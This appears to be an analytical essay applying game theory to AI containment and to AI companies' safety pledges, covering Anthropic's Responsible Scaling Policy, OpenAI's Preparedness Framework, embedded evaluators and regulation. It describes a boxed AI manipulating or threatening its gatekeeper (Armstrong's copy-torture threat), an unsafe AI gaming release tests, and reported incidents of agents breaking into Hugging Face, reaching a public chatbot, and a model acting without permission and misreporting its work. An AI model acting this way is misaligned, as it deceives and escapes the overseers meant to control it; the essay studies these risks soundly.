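One objection is that a gatekeeper who always refuses will also keep a safe AI locked up. Suppose again that the AI is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that releasing it brings a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a harm of 9 if it is unsafe. Always refusing is worth 0, and always releasing is worth −4 on average. A gatekeeper who could tell the two kinds apart would release only safe AIs, averaging 0.5, which a gatekeeper who always refuses gives up.

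One reply is to make release depend on evidence the AI doesn't control. Suppose a separate team runs a test that a safe AI passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. An AI that passes is then 95% likely to be safe, above the 90% threshold. Releasing the AI only if it passes is worth 0.25 on average. But if an unsafe AI can find a way to pass more than about 10.6% of the time, this policy is worse than always refusing. The game's rules don't allow this reply, because the AI in the game is advanced enough to rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts.

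More seriously, every exception gives the AI something new to argue about. Instead of arguing for release directly, it can argue that it has passed the test, that the test it failed was faulty, or that an emergency leaves no time for testing. Management tried to argue away the union's commitment in much the same way. An exception for emergencies is especially risky because an unsafe AI has at least as much reason as a safe one to claim there is an emergency.

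The gatekeeper can write down the conditions beforehand and let people who never see the AI's messages decide whether the AI has met them. But those people then become the real gatekeepers, and the AI can still influence them through the original gatekeeper, who will sincerely argue its case once it has persuaded him.

### Threats from inside the box

A confined AI might also threaten its gatekeeper. In 2010, Stuart Armstrong, who writes about the risks of AI, imagined an AI that says it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of the gatekeeper inside itself. It says it will put each copy in the same situation the gatekeeper was in five minutes ago, and if a copy refuses to release it, torture that copy for a thousand subjective years. It then asks the gatekeeper how sure he is that he is outside the box.

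If he can't tell himself apart from the copies, and there are a million of them, he may put his chance of being the original at about one in a million. In that case, refusing will almost certainly get him tortured. But if he gives in for that reason, the original gives in too, since they all reason alike, and the AI goes free.

The standard reply is that there is no point in threatening someone who is known to refuse. An AI that can copy the gatekeeper perfectly can also predict him perfectly. If he is the kind of person who refuses, all the copies will refuse too, and the AI gains nothing by making the threat. Governments with no-concessions policies hope that kidnappers will reason the same way.

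This reply works better if the threat has some cost to the AI. Suppose it values release at 100 and would lose 10 if the gatekeeper switched it off. It then has reason to threaten him only if it thinks the chance that he will give in is above one in eleven. If he merely says no and carries on talking, a failed threat costs it little or nothing, and even a tiny chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. So a gatekeeper who wants to discourage threats should arrange for them to trigger a shutdown. (The arrangement would sometimes destroy a safe AI over a harmless sentence, as an automatic retaliation system may respond to a false alarm.)

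The reply also requires the AI to know what he will do. An AI with only a text link may know too little about him to predict his answer, and may try the threat in case it works. Such an AI presumably couldn't make faithful copies of him either, but he can't check this. It could also threaten to torture millions of people who merely resemble him, and pity for them might sway him even if he is certain he is the original.

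A harder case is an AI that threatens everyone, whatever it predicts. Once the gatekeeper has refused, the AI gains nothing by torturing the copies, so by Selten's test the threat is empty unless the AI has bound itself to carry it out. It might offer to show him code that proves it has. He can decline to look, as Poulsen and Roos's players learned to do, but that protects him only if the AI expected him to decline before it decided whether to bind itself. If it would have bound itself anyway, he is in the same position as an updateless agent facing a threatener that ignores the agent's policy.

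Whatever the gatekeeper decides about the copies, the threat is evidence about whether the AI is safe. Suppose a safe AI would make such a threat one time in a thousand and an unsafe AI one time in ten. A gatekeeper who had thought the AI equally likely to be safe or unsafe should now put the chance that it is safe at about 1%. Fear of the threat may still lead him to release the AI, but he no longer has any other reason to.

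### Promises from an AI and promises to one

Instead of threatening the gatekeeper, the AI can promise to behave well after its release. The gatekeeper would have to release it before learning whether it kept its word. A large enough penalty for breaking its word would make the promise credible, but releasing the AI may remove the only means anyone had of imposing one. The AI is like the kidnapper's prisoner who swears to keep quiet if freed. The gatekeeper can't tell from the promise whether the AI is sincere, because an insincere AI would make the same one.

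Good behaviour inside the box doesn't show that an AI is safe, because an unsafe AI that wants to get out also has reason to behave well there. Reputation might help if the AI will need people's cooperation for a long time. But *Artificial Influence* (2023), which examines how AI systems persuade people, observes that these systems don't have reputational concerns in the way that humans do. Even an AI that did care about its reputation would have no reason to protect it once it could manage without people, much as the chain store has no reason to fight in its last town. A machine might be able to bind itself by altering its own code, as Kokotajlo suggested, but the gatekeeper would need to read the code and be sure it was the real version.

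A pledge never to trust an AI about anything would go much further than refusing to release one on the strength of its promise, and it would rule out some useful exchanges. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, a rough research note from the AI research group Forethought, starts from the possibility that some systems will develop goals that nobody chose for them. The company that built such a system might still get its help by offering something that serves those goals.

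Suppose the system's help is worth 10 to the company, and helping loses the system 3. The company offers a reward that costs it 2 and is worth 5 to the system. Both gain from the exchange, the company by 8 and the system by 2. If the system helps first, the company can check the work before paying, so it doesn't have to trust the system. But the system has to trust the company, and it expects to gain only if it thinks the chance of payment is above 60%.

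An AI has good reasons to doubt a developer's offer of payment. Forethought points out that developers routinely lie to their systems during tests, so an offer may be another test. Developers also control nearly everything their systems see. A system often can't tell whether it is dealing with its developer or a customer pretending to be the developer, and no law prevents anyone from defrauding it.

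The draft proposes a pair of text markers called honesty tags. The company would promise not to deliberately deceive its systems in any statement between the tags, and would train them to recognise the tags. Only a few designated employees could use the tags, and filters would remove them from anything a customer typed. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the logs and publish a report each quarter. Employees who reported violations would be protected from retaliation.

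The policy has two exceptions. Training text from the internet may contain the tags next to false statements, because people will discuss the policy online. The company may also test some systems with false statements inside the tags, but only if it can't filter the tags out and has trained those systems not to rely on them.

Outside the tags, the company could still use invented situations in its tests. But it would make sure its systems understood the policy, and it would not make false offers of cooperation to versions that didn't understand it, with a similar exception for some adversarial tests. It would also keep the systems it had deployed, along with records of any deception, so it could later compensate those systems for harm they suffered by helping.

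How much a system should believe this depends on the same factors as for any other commitment. Visibility is difficult because the company controls the evidence. Forethought hopes that years of public discussion on the internet will be hard to fake, and that capable systems will be able to tell it from invented text. Publishing the tags would be further evidence that the policy was real, but it would also help impostors use them.

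Enforcement is weaker still. Unlike a corporation's lenders, an AI can't sue. The compliance officer would presumably work for the company being checked, and the company would intend to pay compensation only if doing so didn't significantly harm its other interests. The draft also doesn't specify how the company could change the policy later, though it strongly recommends that any real policy do so. This would matter to an AI deciding whether to help today, because it might not be paid for years.

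## AI companies that pledge to hold a model back

Even if a gatekeeper never gives in, another company may release a similar AI, and the public may face much the same danger. The company that holds its model back can also lose customers, staff and influence to rivals that release theirs. Each company is therefore tempted to release its model because the others do.

### A pause that neither company wants to make alone

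Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to pause until they have adequate safeguards or to keep racing. A's payoff comes first.

| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Companies A and B both prefer pausing together to racing each other. But whatever B does, A's payoff is 2 higher if it races. The same is true for B, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

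If A pledges to pause unconditionally, B gets 6 by pausing or 8 by racing, so it races. A then gets 0, when it would have got 2 without the pledge. An unconditional pledge works only on a rival that is less tempted to race. Suppose racing alone were worth 5, perhaps because B also fears a catastrophe. Each company would then pause if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to pause, so B would pause if it believed A's pledge.

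With the original payoffs, A does better to pledge that it will pause if B pauses and race if B races. B then gets 6 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it pauses. The pledge must also bind A, because once B has paused, A could get 8 instead of 6 by racing. The penalty for breaking the pledge must therefore be more than 2.

A also has to know what B is doing. Suppose A recognises a real pause with probability *v* and mistakes a secret race for a pause with probability *m*. B gets 6*v* on average by pausing and 2 + 6*m* by racing, so it pauses only if *v* − *m* is more than one third. If A recognises 90% of real pauses but also mistakes 60% of secret races for pauses, B races. If both companies make the same conditional pledge, they can keep it by both pausing or by both racing, so they still need some way to start the pause together.

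A regulator could instead fine any company that races. A fine above 2 makes pausing the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. If the regulator catches only half of offenders, the fine has to be above 4. If the rule covers A but not B, A pauses alone and gets 0, as it did under the unconditional pledge.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began with a nearly unconditional pledge. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models' abilities. It promised to test for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power used to train a model grew fourfold, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

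According to a footnote in the policy, the catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. The policy allowed the company to loosen its commitments substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. The board of directors could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

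Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. In May 2025, after several revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

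Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

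Semafor reported blunter comments from others at the company. A board member preferred the flexibility of the new system to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Firstpost cites a statement in which the company blamed heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety pledges are worth anything.

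Anthropic's argument about lone pauses may well be right, since pausing alone is the worst outcome for A in the game. But Anthropic had already considered careless rivals in its 2023 policy and refused to treat them as an excuse. It also led readers to expect mostly incremental changes, with substantial loosening only in an emergency. Ordinary competition isn't such an emergency, and by the company's own account the feared situation had not arrived. Anthropic had the right to amend its policy, but the critics are right that it went back on what it had led people to expect. Anthropic could also release itself from its pledge, whereas the house buyer's opponent had to find a third party and pay for a release.

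### What replaced the pledge

Some pledges in Version 3.0 depend on how Anthropic's rivals are doing. Its two promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
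| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay applies if even one careless rival is close behind, which is when the 2023 pledge would have mattered most. The second promise also requires a lot of evidence. If Anthropic had four competitors, all of them careful, and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have the evidence it needed about all four only 41% of the time. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment.

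Version 3.0 is an improvement in that a breach should be easier to see, although it commits Anthropic to less. Anthropic promises a public risk report every three to six months, outside review of some of those reports, and a third-party check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures. The board can still change the terms, and Anthropic lists three further versions by 26 May 2026, about one a month.

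### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous models. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the other developer's.

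OpenAI and Anthropic both make their restraint depend on what rivals do, but they treat uncertainty about rivals differently. If OpenAI can't tell what a rival has done, its requirements stay in force, because it has promised to confirm a change before adjusting them, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay don't apply if it can't tell. OpenAI's trigger is also easier to observe because it is a rival's release, which is public, while Anthropic's depends on rivals' internal safeguards, which mostly aren't.

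The clause still lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Suppose three companies have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases a model with safeguards that rate 3. If the other three all had OpenAI's clause, each could argue for dropping to 4 and still be more protective than the fourth. OpenAI's promise not to raise overall risk should limit this, but OpenAI itself assesses whether it has kept that promise. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, argues more generally that the framework is so vague about the level of assurance it requires that it "isn't much of a commitment."

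OpenAI can also rewrite the whole framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had begun to do so. The month before, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, although no pledge is known to have required it to do so. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, internal tests found that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet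 the bar".

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the decision as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet the safety standards it set for itself. The bodies that may review such decisions are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The decision may also have been good business, since customers don't want a product that misreports its own work. Suppose a cautious company would shelve such a model 90% of the time and a purely commercial one 60% of the time. A rival that had thought OpenAI equally likely to be either should now raise its estimate that OpenAI is cautious from 50% to 60%. That small change is little help in predicting what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved. OpenAI was also still releasing other models, and had added two to its GPT-6 range the week before, according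 to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

A separate decision that month is better evidence of caution. On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. Its leaders later said the pause had put the company at a competitive disadvantage, which a purely commercial company would be less likely to accept. OpenAI hadn't promised to pause again, so rivals couldn't count on it.

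### Letting evaluators in

The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Such access could help outsiders tell a real pause from a false one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

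The companies then had to agree on terms. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

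On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. OpenAI followed a month later, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, reported in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, with the terms described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and later reporting on the pilot.

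| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff only, unless Apollo involves OpenAI first |
| **Publishing** | Anthropic can't block reports but can ask to remove a few kinds of information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
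| **Explaining gaps** | METR can describe removals and say whether it agrees | Apollo can explain how removals and other limits affect its conclusions |

Anthropic came much closer to keeping its pledge, at least with METR, but it still requires some other evaluators to get its permission before they publish. It is also paying another evaluator, Accenture, directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group.

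Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

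Employees can tell evaluators where to look only if they feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they say.

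### Voluntary accords and legal duties

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord may have made OpenAI's earlier pledge easier to escape. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the accord, and notes that the company cited the accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. A union leader who has to retreat from a promise can likewise cite a second, vaguer one.

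| | Who can see a breach | Who can punish it | Who can rewrite the terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Anthropic's 2023 pause pledge** | Mainly its own staff | Staff, customers and the public, by withdrawing their trust | Its board |
| **OpenAI's adjustment clause** | The public, if OpenAI announces changes as promised | The same groups | OpenAI |
| **Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra** | Nobody, since OpenAI had promised nothing | Nobody | OpenAI, whenever it likes |
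| **Evaluator pledges** | The evaluators, within their access | Evaluators, by publishing or leaving | The company, in talks with each evaluator |
| **White House accord** | Evaluators the company chooses | The public and the government, through political pressure | The signatories and the administration |
| **EU AI Act** | The European Commission | The Commission, with fines | EU lawmakers |

An audit law such as Illinois's takes away a company's choice about whether to let an auditor in. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. If releasing a model early were worth €3 billion, that fine alone wouldn't stop the company. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model, which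 might stop the company by taking away the gain from an early release.

Some laws let the company write its own terms. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for these companies. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

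Both companies also keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices beyond them. Promises made only in the voluntary document may therefore be harder to enforce. Voluntary policies can still influence the law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

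Courts may provide another check. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

OpenAI's leaders have since asked for limits on all developers. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. They argue that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has published its own commercially sensitive figures. If rivals did the same, each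 company could better judge how far the others had progressed. But companies might report false figures, and perplexity doesn't measure whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Each company would still gain by secretly passing a threshold while the others waited, unless somebody could catch it and impose a penalty larger than the gain.
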